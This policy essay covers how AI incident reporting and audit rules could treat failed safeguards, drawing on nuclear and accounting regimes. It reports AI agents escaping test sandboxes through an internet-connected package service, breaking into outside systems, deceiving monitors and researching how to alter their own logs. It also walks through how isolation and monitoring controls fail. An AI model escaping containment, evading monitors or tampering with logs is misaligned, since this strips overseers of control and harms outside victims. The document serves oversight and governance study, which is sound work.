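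OpenAI's request is much narrower. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Engadget, the company asked California to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents", meaning conduct that "could bypass" an outside organisation's security and expose its private data. It also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security controls.

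The word "could" helps because it would cover failed attacks. But the proposal concerns outside victims. It closely fits the Hugging Face breach and probably fits Anthropic's hacking incidents. It does not cover the visa applications, the false police tip, or an attack by agents on the developer's own systems, such as the one at OpenAI on 19 July. The quoted text also includes a call for monitoring but no duty to report what the developer finds. That may only be loose wording in a short post, but a legislator would have to add the duty.

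### Federal demands and voluntary practices

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, on 4 October. Within a week it told developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. Accounts differ on how binding this instruction is. TRT Haber treats it as the first binding instruction to the industry. UA.News, relaying reports by Anadolu Agency and Axios, says the task force called disclosure a national security duty but did not specify how it would check compliance or punish a company that refused.

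Its head, Jay Clayton, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). This suggests that officials had not yet created a mandatory duty, so the October demand is best understood as political pressure. Such pressure can be effective, especially on companies that want government contracts, but developers have no published definition of "incident" or "immediately" to follow.

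The task force has put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. In early November, Hoefer described the federal system as still being built. The task force has 120 days from its creation, until 1 February 2027, to send the president its recommendations.

In mid-October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. NIST had been working on the subject since at least May, when *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) outlined the problem in light of the administration's AI Action Plan.

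The practices define a "super intelligence control incident" ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). As Hoefer summarises it, an incident requires an agent to take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator uses to limit the task or preserve human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. A control near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

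This is the closest successor to SB 1047's control clause, and in some ways it is better drafted. It has no harm or risk condition, and the word "policies" means it covers administrative controls. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident. They probably are, although Anthropic could argue that filling in a form is not a "significant" action.

The definition is also narrower than the old clause because it requires an agent to act. A forgotten internet connection that the model never uses is therefore not a control incident, though it could still be a near miss, since an escape by a model with hacking skills was reasonably foreseeable. A thief who defeats a lock causes a cybersecurity incident rather than a control incident, and an attacker who tricks an agent with hidden instructions does not cause a control incident either.

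Developers that follow the practices preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, analyse root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system. They can choose whether to share information about incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

### The bills in Congress

Representative Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would designate the models the bill covers. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists certain dangerous capabilities and attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown among the reportable events.

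This bill would often require a developer to report a failed safeguard before anyone was hurt. It would also make some capabilities reportable even if every safeguard had worked, as the California committee proposed in July 2025. Its near-miss clause is narrower and would not cover the visa applications, because it requires that serious harm was reasonably likely.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is a broader bill covering risk management, audits and incident reporting. It grew out of a discussion draft of 4 June. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft required large developers to report critical safety incidents. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, its transparency rules resembled those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The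 draft also used California's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion. If the bill also kept the state definition, most control failures without harm would stay unreported.

A weak federal definition would matter a great deal, because the bill was meant to displace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By 1 December, Trahan was instead reworking the bill and might proceed without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). The new version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict.

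A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would instead require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow them or shut them down, and would give federal officials emergency powers to intervene (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). Losing that ability would be a serious control failure, but the requirement to keep it would not in itself oblige developers to report the loss.

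Pressure for legislation has grown. More than 20 state attorneys general have asked Congress to regulate large AI models, and Moran now co-chairs a House caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI failures. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. But any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

### Would wider reporting backfire?

A broad duty could bring a small office more reports than it can handle. Anthropic's second search, which covered about 481 million transcripts, gives some idea of the scale. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those, and the company found the same four hacking incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

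A law that required a report for every sign of internet access would be unworkable, but one limited to actual entry into other people's systems would have produced four reports from this search. These figures come from Anthropic and depend on how well its model reviewed the transcripts. They also exclude smaller failures such as the visa applications, so they show only that the most serious category is small enough to report case by case.

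The rest could go into tiers. Developers might report stolen weights and intrusions into other companies' systems within days, and less serious defeats of a safeguard within a month. They could count trivial slips, such as a forgotten connection, in a periodic summary, perhaps the quarterly one that large developers already send to California. Officials could still notice if the number of these slips rose from two to twenty. Developers would have some incentive to put embarrassing cases in the lowest tier, so the law would need examples and officials would need the power to ask for details.

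The fear of self-incrimination is harder to answer. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. American companies, unlike individuals, have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination. Timothy Laseter, a professor at the University of Virginia's business school, told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be for companies to hide vulnerabilities because reporting them automatically brought punishment or a shutdown. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which followed months of voluntary disclosures, probably did not reassure companies' lawyers about reporting.

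Laseter's concern is a good reason to avoid automatic penalties, but a weaker reason to leave disclosure voluntary. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Laseter's colleague Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls, in which companies sometimes find defects that customers and regulators cannot observe. The government therefore has reason to reward early reports while keeping the power to act when a company stays silent.

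A safe harbour could do this by barring the use of a prompt report as evidence against the company, as Moran's bill largely would. The protection should cover the report but not the underlying conduct. Otherwise a developer could run a reckless test, report it and escape liability for the damage. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible because nobody yet knows how much protection companies need before they will report candidly.

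Wider reporting requirements could also discourage developers from looking for faults. If the duty to report begins when a developer discovers a fault, each search creates legal risk. Without a search, faults can go unnoticed. Anthropic's models had been breaking into real systems since January, and the company found out only after a competitor's disclosure prompted a search.

The remedy is to require developers to search for incidents, so that not looking is no longer the easier option. OpenAI's request for monitoring would do part of this, and GovAI's rules on preserving data would let others check the search. Scott Kupor, the vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said that the government would not simply wait for companies to report on themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Officials would also have to avoid ranking developers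 by the number of incidents they report, because for the first few years the company that reports the most may well be the one that searched hardest.

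## How nuclear and financial rules define a failed control

US nuclear plants and listed companies already have to disclose failed safeguards, even if nobody has been hurt or lost money. The reactor rules date from 1983, and the rules for company accounts come mostly from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Both sets of rules spell out which failures are serious enough to disclose, whereas SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act used the word "critical" without defining it.

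### Losing a safety function

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and oversees US reactors. Under eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, in the version of July 2026, an operator must notify the NRC of any problem that "could have prevented the fulfillment of the safety function" of the equipment it needs to:

- shut down the reactor and keep it safely shut down;
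- remove residual heat, which the fuel gives off even after shutdown;
- control the release of radioactive material;
- mitigate the consequences of an accident.

Because of the words "could have", an operator must report a system that would not have worked, even if it was never needed. The cause may be broken equipment, a procedural error, or a newly discovered flaw in the plant's design or analysis. An operator who finds that a safeguard was inadequate from the start therefore cannot argue that nothing failed, an argument that an AI developer could have made under SB 1047.

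| Deadline | Examples of what the operator must report |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | Declaration of an emergency; an authorised departure from the Technical Specifications, the operating limits in the plant's licence |
| 4 hours | Start of a shutdown that the Specifications require; unplanned activation of the system that shuts down a running reactor |
| 8 hours | Possible loss of a safety function; serious degradation of the plant or its main safety barriers |
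| 60 days | Written report on most of these events |

An operator that discovers a fault after it has disappeared doesn't have to give the eight-hour notice, but must still file a written report if the fault existed within the previous three years. Anthropic's January incident, which the company found in August, would fall well within that period.

Operators can also withdraw a report, which makes the short deadlines easier to meet. In one case described by the NRC, an operator reported what looked like widespread damage to its fuel. Further tests showed that the abnormal readings came from material trapped in deposits on the fuel, and the operator retracted the report with the agency's approval. In another case, an operator withdrew a report of a manual shutdown because staff had followed a written procedure, but NRC staff disagreed and the report stood. An AI developer with 72 hours to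 file could likewise report what it knows, then retract the report if the logs show that nothing happened.

The reactor rules exempt safety system activations from reporting when they are part of a planned test, much as California excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The NRC interprets this exemption strictly. In one example, maintenance staff knew that a temporary electrical connection might slip and set off several systems. They noted the risk in the work request and briefed the operating staff. When the connection slipped, the operator still had to tell the NRC within 60 days, in writing or by telephone, because staff had foreseen the activation but not planned it. By the same reasoning, a developer that knew its model might escape from a test would still have to report the escape.

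### When a backup excuses the failure

Nuclear plants duplicate much of their safety equipment in parallel sets called trains. An operator does not have to report the failure of an individual component if redundant equipment in the same system was available and could have done the job.

The NRC's *Event Reporting Guidelines*, last fully revised in 2013, keep this exception narrow. A backup in a different system does not count, so the loss of a plant's own emergency power is reportable even if the outside grid is working. If a safety system has only one train, its loss is reportable even when the licence allows the plant to run without it for a few days. The operator does not have to report planned maintenance under an approved procedure, or equipment that is degraded but can still perform its function. In doubtful cases, a fault is reportable if there is a "reasonable expectation" that it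 would have prevented the safety function.

The exception also doesn't apply when one cause affects both the equipment and its backup. Suppose a standby pump seizes in a test, and staff find the wrong lubricant in it and then in the second pump. The second pump never failed, because nobody ran it, but the NRC would require a report because that pump would presumably have seized too.

AI developers have a similar problem with automated monitors. The reasoning that misled Anthropic's monitors about the Mythos 5 attack could also have misled a second monitor built on a similar model.

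### A flow controller that nobody needed

One example in the guidance appears to come from a real boiling-water reactor, though the NRC does not name the plant. While preparing for a routine test, the operator found that a flow controller in the high-pressure coolant injection system was not working. This system pumps water into a reactor that has lost coolant but is still under high pressure. The operator declared the whole system inoperable.

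The event was reportable even though there was no accident and the licence allowed the plant to keep running for seven days as long as four other cooling systems remained available. This was because the system was meant to remove heat and mitigate an accident, it had only one train, and the four other systems did not count as redundant equipment within it. The operator notified the NRC within 28 minutes and called again after repairing an amplifier.

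A written report on such an event must contain far more than California's four items. eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires the report to give the cause and mechanism of each failure, if known, how the operator discovered it, which other equipment could have done the same job, and what the operator will do to prevent it from happening again. The report must also mention earlier similar events at the plant. An equivalent rule for AI would have required OpenAI to disclose the May and June warnings in any report on the July breach.

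The NRC also posts new notifications on its public website every working morning, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #2*. This is a weak precedent for publishing AI incident reports, because the NRC handles sabotage under a separate rule, and many AI control failures are security failures that a thief could exploit.

The NRC has also found some of its own requirements excessive. Its *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut back the reporting of events "of little or no safety significance". In 2021, after a petition, the Commission told its staff to proceed with a rule on non-emergency notifications, and the staff's proposal would eliminate some of them. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) shows that the agency later merged this work into a wider rule, which it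 hoped to publish in final form in November 2026. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) describes a broad revision of licensing and oversight that the NRC proposed in September to remove outdated requirements.

This history supports the case for narrow triggers, but by the time the NRC narrowed its rules in 2000, it had seventeen years of reports and could see which kinds had been useless. A state office that has received few or no AI incident reports has much less evidence for making that judgment.

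### Three grades of deficiency in company accounts

AS 2201, the PCAOB's standard for auditing internal controls, sorts control deficiencies into three grades.

| Grade | Test | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | The control does not let staff prevent or detect errors in time during their normal work | Management |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee financial reporting | Management and the audit committee, the board members who oversee the accounts |
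| Material weakness | A reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or detect a material error in its accounts in time | Management, the audit committee and the public |

A control failure's grade depends on how likely the controls are to miss an error and how large that error could be. A "reasonable possibility" is anything more than remote, so the error need not be probable. An error is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. The standard expressly does not require an actual error.

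If a company has a material weakness at the end of its financial year, its management must describe the weakness in the annual report and may not call the controls effective. Larger companies also need an auditor's opinion on their controls, and a material weakness makes that opinion adverse. But a company that finds a material weakness in March, fixes it and shows by December that the repair works can usually report effective controls for the year. Annual reporting therefore reveals lasting weaknesses but would not alert anyone to an emergency.

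The same fault can move up a grade. Suppose a manufacturer may record a sale only once the goods have shipped. At the end of each quarter, a clerk is supposed to check that the last week's sales, worth about $30 million, shipped in time. She is overworked and skips the check for two quarters. The auditor considers any error above $5 million material.

If the finance director separately compared the quarter's total sales with the carrier's shipping records and investigated any difference above $1 million, he would catch a material error even without the clerk's check. Because the audit committee should know that staff ignored a required control for half a year, the auditor would probably still call the skipped check a significant deficiency, but the public would not be told about it.

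Without the director's comparison, the same mistake by the clerk would mean that $6 million of sales could appear in the wrong quarter without anyone noticing. The fault would then be a material weakness, even if every sale had been recorded correctly, and the company would have to disclose it to investors if it remained at the end of the year. The result would be the same if the director made his comparison but investigated only differences above $10 million. Auditors call a second control like the director's comparison a compensating control, and it counts only if it is precise enough to catch a material error.

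### Two meanings for "critical failure"

A legislature could borrow the reactor test and call a control failure critical if the failure could have prevented the developer from performing a named safety function and no backup in the same system was working. The functions might be keeping model weights in the developer's custody, keeping agents under test off other people's computers, blocking help with weapons of mass destruction, and ensuring that humans can notice and stop what a model is doing.

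OpenAI's package service shows how this would work, because no other control stopped the agents once they got through it. If a rule had named containing test agents as a function and set the same deadline as for reactors, OpenAI would have had to report within eight hours of noticing the internet access in late May, about six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. Nobody would have had to decide whether the agents were deceptive or how much they had increased the risk of a catastrophe.

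The accounting test would make a failure critical if it left a reasonable possibility that the developer would miss a very serious event. In accounting, the event is a misstatement in the accounts, which may later lead investors to lose money. The closest equivalent for AI is an event that comes before the harm, such as the theft of weights or an agent's escape. If the event were instead the death of a hundred people, hardly any single failure would qualify, because the chance of such a disaster usually stays remote.

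If a log-in system lets everyone through but a second log-in still protects the weights, neither test would treat the failure as critical, provided the second log-in belongs to the same system and works.

The reactor and accounting tests differ over a filter that stops all but one in a million requests for help with biological weapons. Because the filter is still working, it would probably not count as a failure under the reactor test. An auditor applying the accounting test would ask what the one missed request could lead to and whether anything else would catch it. If it could produce a full set of instructions and no other control would stop it, the filter could have a critical weakness. The accounting test therefore suits controls that work most of the time, as classifiers do, but the reactor test is easier to apply within hours.

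The middle accounting grade, significant deficiency, would also be useful in AI incident laws, which currently distinguish only between failures that a developer must report to the state and all others. A significant deficiency is reported to the board but not to the public. This would be sensible for the log-in fault, since the directors could order a repair without adding to the state's workload.

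### Where the comparison fails

The reactor test works because operators and the NRC agree on which equipment matters before anything breaks, using the plant's licence and safety analysis. The test covers safety-related equipment that the licence requires to be operable and that the safety analysis relies on in an accident.

AI developers mostly choose their own controls. California makes large developers publish a safety framework, but no official approves the list of safeguards in it. A developer that had to report the loss of any control in its framework would have a reason to list fewer of them. Even if a statute named the functions, somebody would still need to define the systems that perform them, which reactor engineers have done in advance and AI developers have not. A model's trained refusals and the classifier that screens its answers could count as two trains of one system, and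 a nine-hour classifier outage might then be excused. If they counted as separate systems, the outage would be reportable.

Financial auditors have a different advantage because they can express the possible error in dollars. The clerk's skipped check put $30 million of sales in doubt, and the auditor could compare that with a $5 million threshold. No one can similarly calculate how much an open internet connection raises the chance of a mass-casualty attack. California's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" uses a form of the accounting term "material" without a comparable measure.

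The reactor test is therefore the better model for urgent reports. A legislature can list functions, and officials can improve the list, but nobody yet knows how to measure catastrophic risk precisely enough to grade a control failure by its size. The accounting grades would fit better in the quarterly summaries, where developers have time to consider how several weaknesses combine.

### A national-security incident regime

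*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) offers one way to make up for the missing list of functions. Ortega, who works at Apollo Research, compares frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research. He calls all four "security-critical" because their worst accidents could kill thousands of people in a short time. He draws on the three older sectors to argue that a regime should define incidents clearly in advance and include near misses and other early signs of harm.

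His proposal has three stages. First, before releasing a frontier system to the public, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose unacceptable dangers. The developer might claim, for example, that the system cannot help a technically skilled person without cybersecurity expertise to find and exploit software flaws, and must support each claim with evidence. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the case. Second, the developer must notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency coordinates an emergency response if necessary. Third, the agency investigates, with extensive access to the system, and can require all relevant developers, including those that had no incident, to improve their safeguards.

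The national security case serves part of the purpose of a reactor's safety analysis, since it records in advance what the developer is relying on. If the case claimed that a classifier blocks weapons requests, a nine-hour outage of that classifier would clearly weaken the claim. The definition also covers events in which every control worked as designed, such as new research showing that a model is better at hacking than its developer believed.

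But "weakens" has no lower limit, so an outside researcher's mildly worrying test result could start a 24-hour deadline. The reactor rule, by contrast, requires a fault that could have defeated a whole safety function. The developer also writes the case, so it could reduce its reporting duties by making fewer or vaguer claims. To prevent this, an agency would have to review the claims before release, much as the NRC reviews a reactor's design before licensing it.

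The proposal's scope is also dated. Ortega limits it to publicly deployed systems, though he notes that developers could in principle write national security cases for internal systems too. In March 2025 he judged that the systems of the time probably did not threaten national security. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release, so under the proposal OpenAI would not have written a national security case for it, and its escape would not have counted as an incident.

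## Auditing a developer's controls

Reactor inspectors and financial auditors examine safeguards before anything has gone wrong. No US law yet requires such checks at frontier AI developers, but Illinois will from 2028. In an audit, an outsider compares what a company does with a stated standard and signs an opinion. An audit can reveal weaknesses that would never appear in an incident report, such as an approval rule that staff have ignored for a year without causing an incident.

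### The audit clause in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required each developer of a covered model to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026. In AGORA's copy of the bill, the auditor checks compliance with the whole section that contains the developer's safety duties, including cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut a model down, reasonable care and the 72-hour incident report. An auditor who found an unreported incident would therefore have had to record it as noncompliance.

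The auditor also had to give "a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls", including whether the developer had appointed senior staff to ensure compliance and given them the authority to do so. This covers the common problem of staff who have authority only on paper. If a head of safety is formally allowed to stop a release, but the product team has never waited for her answer, the auditor should report it.

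Two other provisions would have made the auditor's job easier. The developer would have had to write its safety protocol objectively and specifically enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether it had been followed. A promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards would not have met that standard. The developer would also have had to record its safety tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them.

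The schedule was a worse problem, because the state agency had until January 2027 to write binding rules for auditors, a year after the first audits were due. The bill's penalty provision for auditors also cited the paragraph requiring the developer to publish the report, when the drafters evidently meant the next one, which forbids auditors to make material misrepresentations. The error would have made little difference, because the bill also penalised auditors for intentional or reckless violations of the other audit rules.

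### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois adopted much of this clause in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed it. California and New York have no such requirement.

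The Act has two starting dates, which probably explains why law firms disagree about when it applies. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a safety framework and an audit begin on 1 January 2028. Since those two duties start on the same day, an audit early in 2028 would have very little to examine. The Act sets no deadline for completing the audit, so a sensible developer and auditor would wait until the framework had been in use for some months.

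| | SB 1047 | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All the developer's safety duties, including incident reports | The framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and truthful statements about them |
| What the auditor reports | Any noncompliance found | Whether the developer "substantially complied", and any material deviations |
| Internal controls | Detailed assessment | Detailed assessment |
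| Independence | Details left to regulations | No financial interest in each other; payment may not depend on the result |
| Access | Unredacted materials, as necessary | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules |
| Publication | Redacted report | Summary and redacted report, within 30 days of receipt |
| Can the state see the full report? | Yes, on request | No express right |

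The Illinois Act covers incident reporting in a different section from the one the auditor examines. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so the auditor will look at that procedure. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to check whether the developer filed the reports it owed.

"Substantially complied" has no definition either. It lets an auditor overlook small lapses, which is reasonable because listing every late signature would make the serious findings harder to notice. For material deviations, the auditor must also explain the reason, so readers can tell a deliberate departure from an oversight.

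The access clause covers "materials", which plainly includes documents and records. It is less clear whether the clause lets the auditor interview staff, or put an attacker inside a test environment to see whether the attacker can get out. The auditor could argue that assessing an internal control requires testing it. A reluctant developer could answer that a live system isn't a material. The two sides should settle this in the contract before the work starts.

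The developer must publish a high-level summary and the redacted report, and send the redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both may request access to the report, but only "with redactions", which seems to give them little more than the public already has. Elsewhere, the Act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public-records requests, so the drafters must have expected officials to obtain one somehow. SB 1047 gave the Attorney General the full report on request.

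Under the text that the Illinois Senate passed and the House left unamended, a developer that skips the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. The same penalties apply to a developer that breaks its own framework, so an auditor who describes a material deviation from the framework may be giving the Attorney General most of what is needed to bring a case.

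### California's auditor laws and the White House accord

California enacted two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide who can become an "independent verification organization", an auditor with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider each applicant's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence, and set procedures for removing auditors that do poor work.

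Under an express provision of the Act, developers need not engage such an organisation. They have a modest incentive to do so, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system may treat an audit to a recognised standard as relevant, though not conclusive. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the law a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. That is fair for the scheme of designating auditors, but Illinois was first to require the audits.

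The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 (summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit". They must avoid relationships that would impair their objectivity, may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, and may not retaliate against whistleblowers. The state can remove auditors who break the rules from the register. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules.

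SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, an auditor doing an Illinois audit of a San Francisco developer may have to register in California, because the same controls also help the developer meet California's framework requirement.

The Associated Press reported that the White House accord of 29 September 2026 also provides for an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee. Six companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor would break no law. It would not replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if the substitute requires an equivalent independent audit.

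### Following the framework and having controls that work

Suppose a developer's framework requires an engineer to complete a twelve-item checklist before each hacking test. She completes it every time and signs the form. But the checklist leaves out the internal service from which the test machines download software, which is connected to the internet. The developer has complied with its framework even though the test machines are not properly isolated.

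This developer would pass an audit of compliance but fail an audit of effectiveness, which examines whether the control achieves its purpose. The financial auditors' standard requires both kinds of test.

The Illinois Act is mainly about compliance, but it also requires the framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations". The annual auditor can check that those assessments took place, but the developer largely decides how demanding they are.

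Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reads the duty more broadly, telling clients to expect to demonstrate "the actual effectiveness of risk mitigation measures". The best support for this reading is the detailed assessment of internal controls, which would normally cover whether the controls work. The Act also requires "generally accepted auditing standards", under which auditors routinely examine the design of controls. But the first opinion the Act requires, and the one most people will read, is about substantial compliance.

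California's legislators considered separating the two kinds of audit. An earlier version of SB 813, which the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have created a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard". The second would have covered the safety, security and robustness of a system in operation. Neither standard is in the final law.

Auditors have decent reasons to start with compliance. Two competent auditors should agree on whether an executive signed a form on time, but they may well disagree about whether a sandbox would contain a model that is better at hacking than any they have tested. An opinion on effectiveness also goes out of date quickly, because isolation that worked in January may not contain the model that the company trains in June. But the company writes the framework it is audited against, so if the audit checks only compliance,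 the company can pass more easily by promising less.

### One audit: the criteria and the design

Suppose an auditor examines a large developer for 2029. That year, the company ran 12,000 tests of its models' hacking skills and switched off a safeguard 400 times for testing or maintenance. The auditor looks at two controls: the isolation of the test environments and the rule that a senior person must approve each switch-off.

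The published framework covers both in one sentence: "We test dangerous capabilities in secure environments, and senior leaders approve exceptions to our safeguards." Nobody could test that. "Secure" might mean almost anything, and an approval a week later is still an approval. So the auditor and the company first agree on two criteria:

- During a hacking test, no program inside the environment can exchange data with a machine outside it, except for an internal package service that supplies software.
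- Before anyone switches off a safeguard, one of five named executives approves in writing the reason, the scope and the time at which it comes back on.

If the company refuses to be this specific, the auditor should report as a finding that the framework is too vague to audit. SB 1047 would have treated that vagueness as a violation.

The auditor next examines the design by following a single test from the engineer's request to the machine's shutdown and mapping every route by which data could leave. An automatic check confirms that the network is closed, but it runs only on environments the company built, and contractors supply some of the others. The package service is also a concern because it serves many teams and has its own internet connection. OpenAI's agents got out through a service of this kind in 2026.

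The approval control has a simpler fault. The software requires a ticket number before an engineer can switch off a safeguard, but it accepts any number, even one for an unapproved ticket, so the control works only if engineers remember to get approval first.

These are all weaknesses in design, which the auditor has found without sampling. The company might still have been careful all year, so the auditor now tests how the controls operated.

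### Choosing and testing the samples

To sample the tests, the auditor takes a list of them from the software that schedules them and compares it with the bills for computing time to find any that are missing. A missing test is more likely than most to have skipped the controls, and a sample drawn from the list alone would never include it.

To find safeguards that were switched off without approval, the auditor needs to start with the log of changes to the safeguards and look for the approval that should go with each one. The file of signed approvals would not reveal these cases because it includes only changes that were approved.

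Asking staff whether they follow the rule gives the weakest evidence. Documents are better, and repeating the control is better still. The auditor picks 59 tests at random, rebuilds each environment from its saved settings, and tries to connect to the outside. All 59 attempts fail. The auditor also picks 59 cases in which a safeguard was switched off and compares the time of each approval with the time of the switch-off.

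Two of the 59 switch-offs are exceptions. In one, which involved a model in a sealed environment, an executive approved the change three hours late. In the other, an engineer turned off the public service's filter against biological-weapons questions for forty minutes to install an update, and nobody approved the switch-off. The logs show no dangerous questions during that time.

### What 59 clean samples show

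If a control fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that n random samples contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. The auditor chooses n to make that chance small enough:

(1 − p)^n = 1 − confidence

If an auditor checks 59 randomly chosen tests and finds no isolation failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that isolation failed in fewer than about 5% of all the tests. If isolation had failed in 5% of them, the chance of finding no failures in a sample of 59 would be 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times, or just under 5%.

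Five per cent of 12,000 tests is still 600 open environments. That level of assurance is common for a control over invoices, where mistakes are typically small and can be corrected later. But a single open environment may be enough for an agent to break into another company.

Suppose that isolation in fact failed in six of the 12,000 tests, or one in 2,000. A sample of 59 would miss all six about 97% of the time. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the formula requires about 5,990 samples, half of the year's tests. (The true number is nearer 4,700, because the formula ignores the fact that the auditor never draws the same test twice.)

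A sample is much more useful if the auditor takes the design fault into account when choosing it. If all six failures occurred among 300 tests in contractors' environments, a sample of 59 of those tests would include at least one failure about 73% of the time.

The two exceptions among the switch-offs are 3.4% of the sample, but the true rate could be as high as about 10%, or some 40 of the year's 400 switch-offs. The auditor has little reason to stop at a sample here, because both logs are electronic and a short program can compare them for all 400.

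A program searches the network logs of outgoing connections for all 12,000 tests and finds the six environments with an open internet connection. In five of them the model never used the connection. In the sixth it downloaded a harmless piece of software from a public website. Log review can find rare events with little effort, but only if somebody thought to record them. It can also miss events if the records are altered, and the agents in the Hugging Face breach had researched how to alter their own.

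Random sampling is a poor way to find rare events, as Anthropic's experience shows. The company's first search found three intrusions among 141,006 test runs. A random sample of 59 runs would have missed all three 99.9% of the time, and an auditor would have had to read about 89,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one. An auditor who checked whether the connection was open, instead of looking for attacks, might have found the underlying fault far sooner.

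The auditor can't learn from samples or logs how well the isolation would hold against a model that was trying to get out. A capable agent looks for a weak point and can use it every time once it has found one, so its escapes don't happen at random once in 2,000 runs. The auditor therefore also hires a red team to attack the isolation, and gives it a strong model and two weeks inside a test environment. The team gets out through the package service on the ninth day.

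### Grading the exceptions

For each exception, the auditor records what the criterion required, what happened, why, and what could have resulted, then assigns a grade. The grades below are those used in audits of company accounts, with an agent's escape or a serious misuse of the model replacing a material error.

| Exception | Kind of failure | Grade | Should the company have reported it? |
|---|---|---|---|
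| Six open environments | Bad design: the check left out contractors | Material weakness | Not under present state laws; probably under SB 1047 |
| Red team escaped through the package service | Bad design | Material weakness | Not under present state laws; doubtful under SB 1047 |
| Approval three hours late | Not operated as designed | Deficiency | No |
| Filter off for forty minutes without approval | Not operated as designed, and the software allowed it | Significant deficiency or material weakness | Not under present state laws; possibly under SB 1047 |

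The open environments are a material weakness because no other control kept the model off the internet. An alarm on outgoing traffic could have lowered the severity grade if somebody had been monitoring it. Only six tests were affected, but the grade depends on what could have happened in them.

How severely the auditor grades the missing approval depends on how the model behaves without the filter, which the auditor has to test. If the model reliably refuses questions about biological weapons, the refusals partly make up for the lapse. If a well-known trick gets past the refusals, the company gave the public access to a dangerous capability for forty minutes, and only luck kept anyone from using it.

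None of the four is a critical safety incident under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, because nobody was hurt and no model deceived the developer. SB 1047 would probably have covered the open environments, assuming the models could do serious damage by hacking. It is less clear whether it would have covered the red team's escape. A reactor operator must report a newly discovered design flaw, but SB 1047 required a "failure", and a developer could argue that a successful test helps prevent failures.

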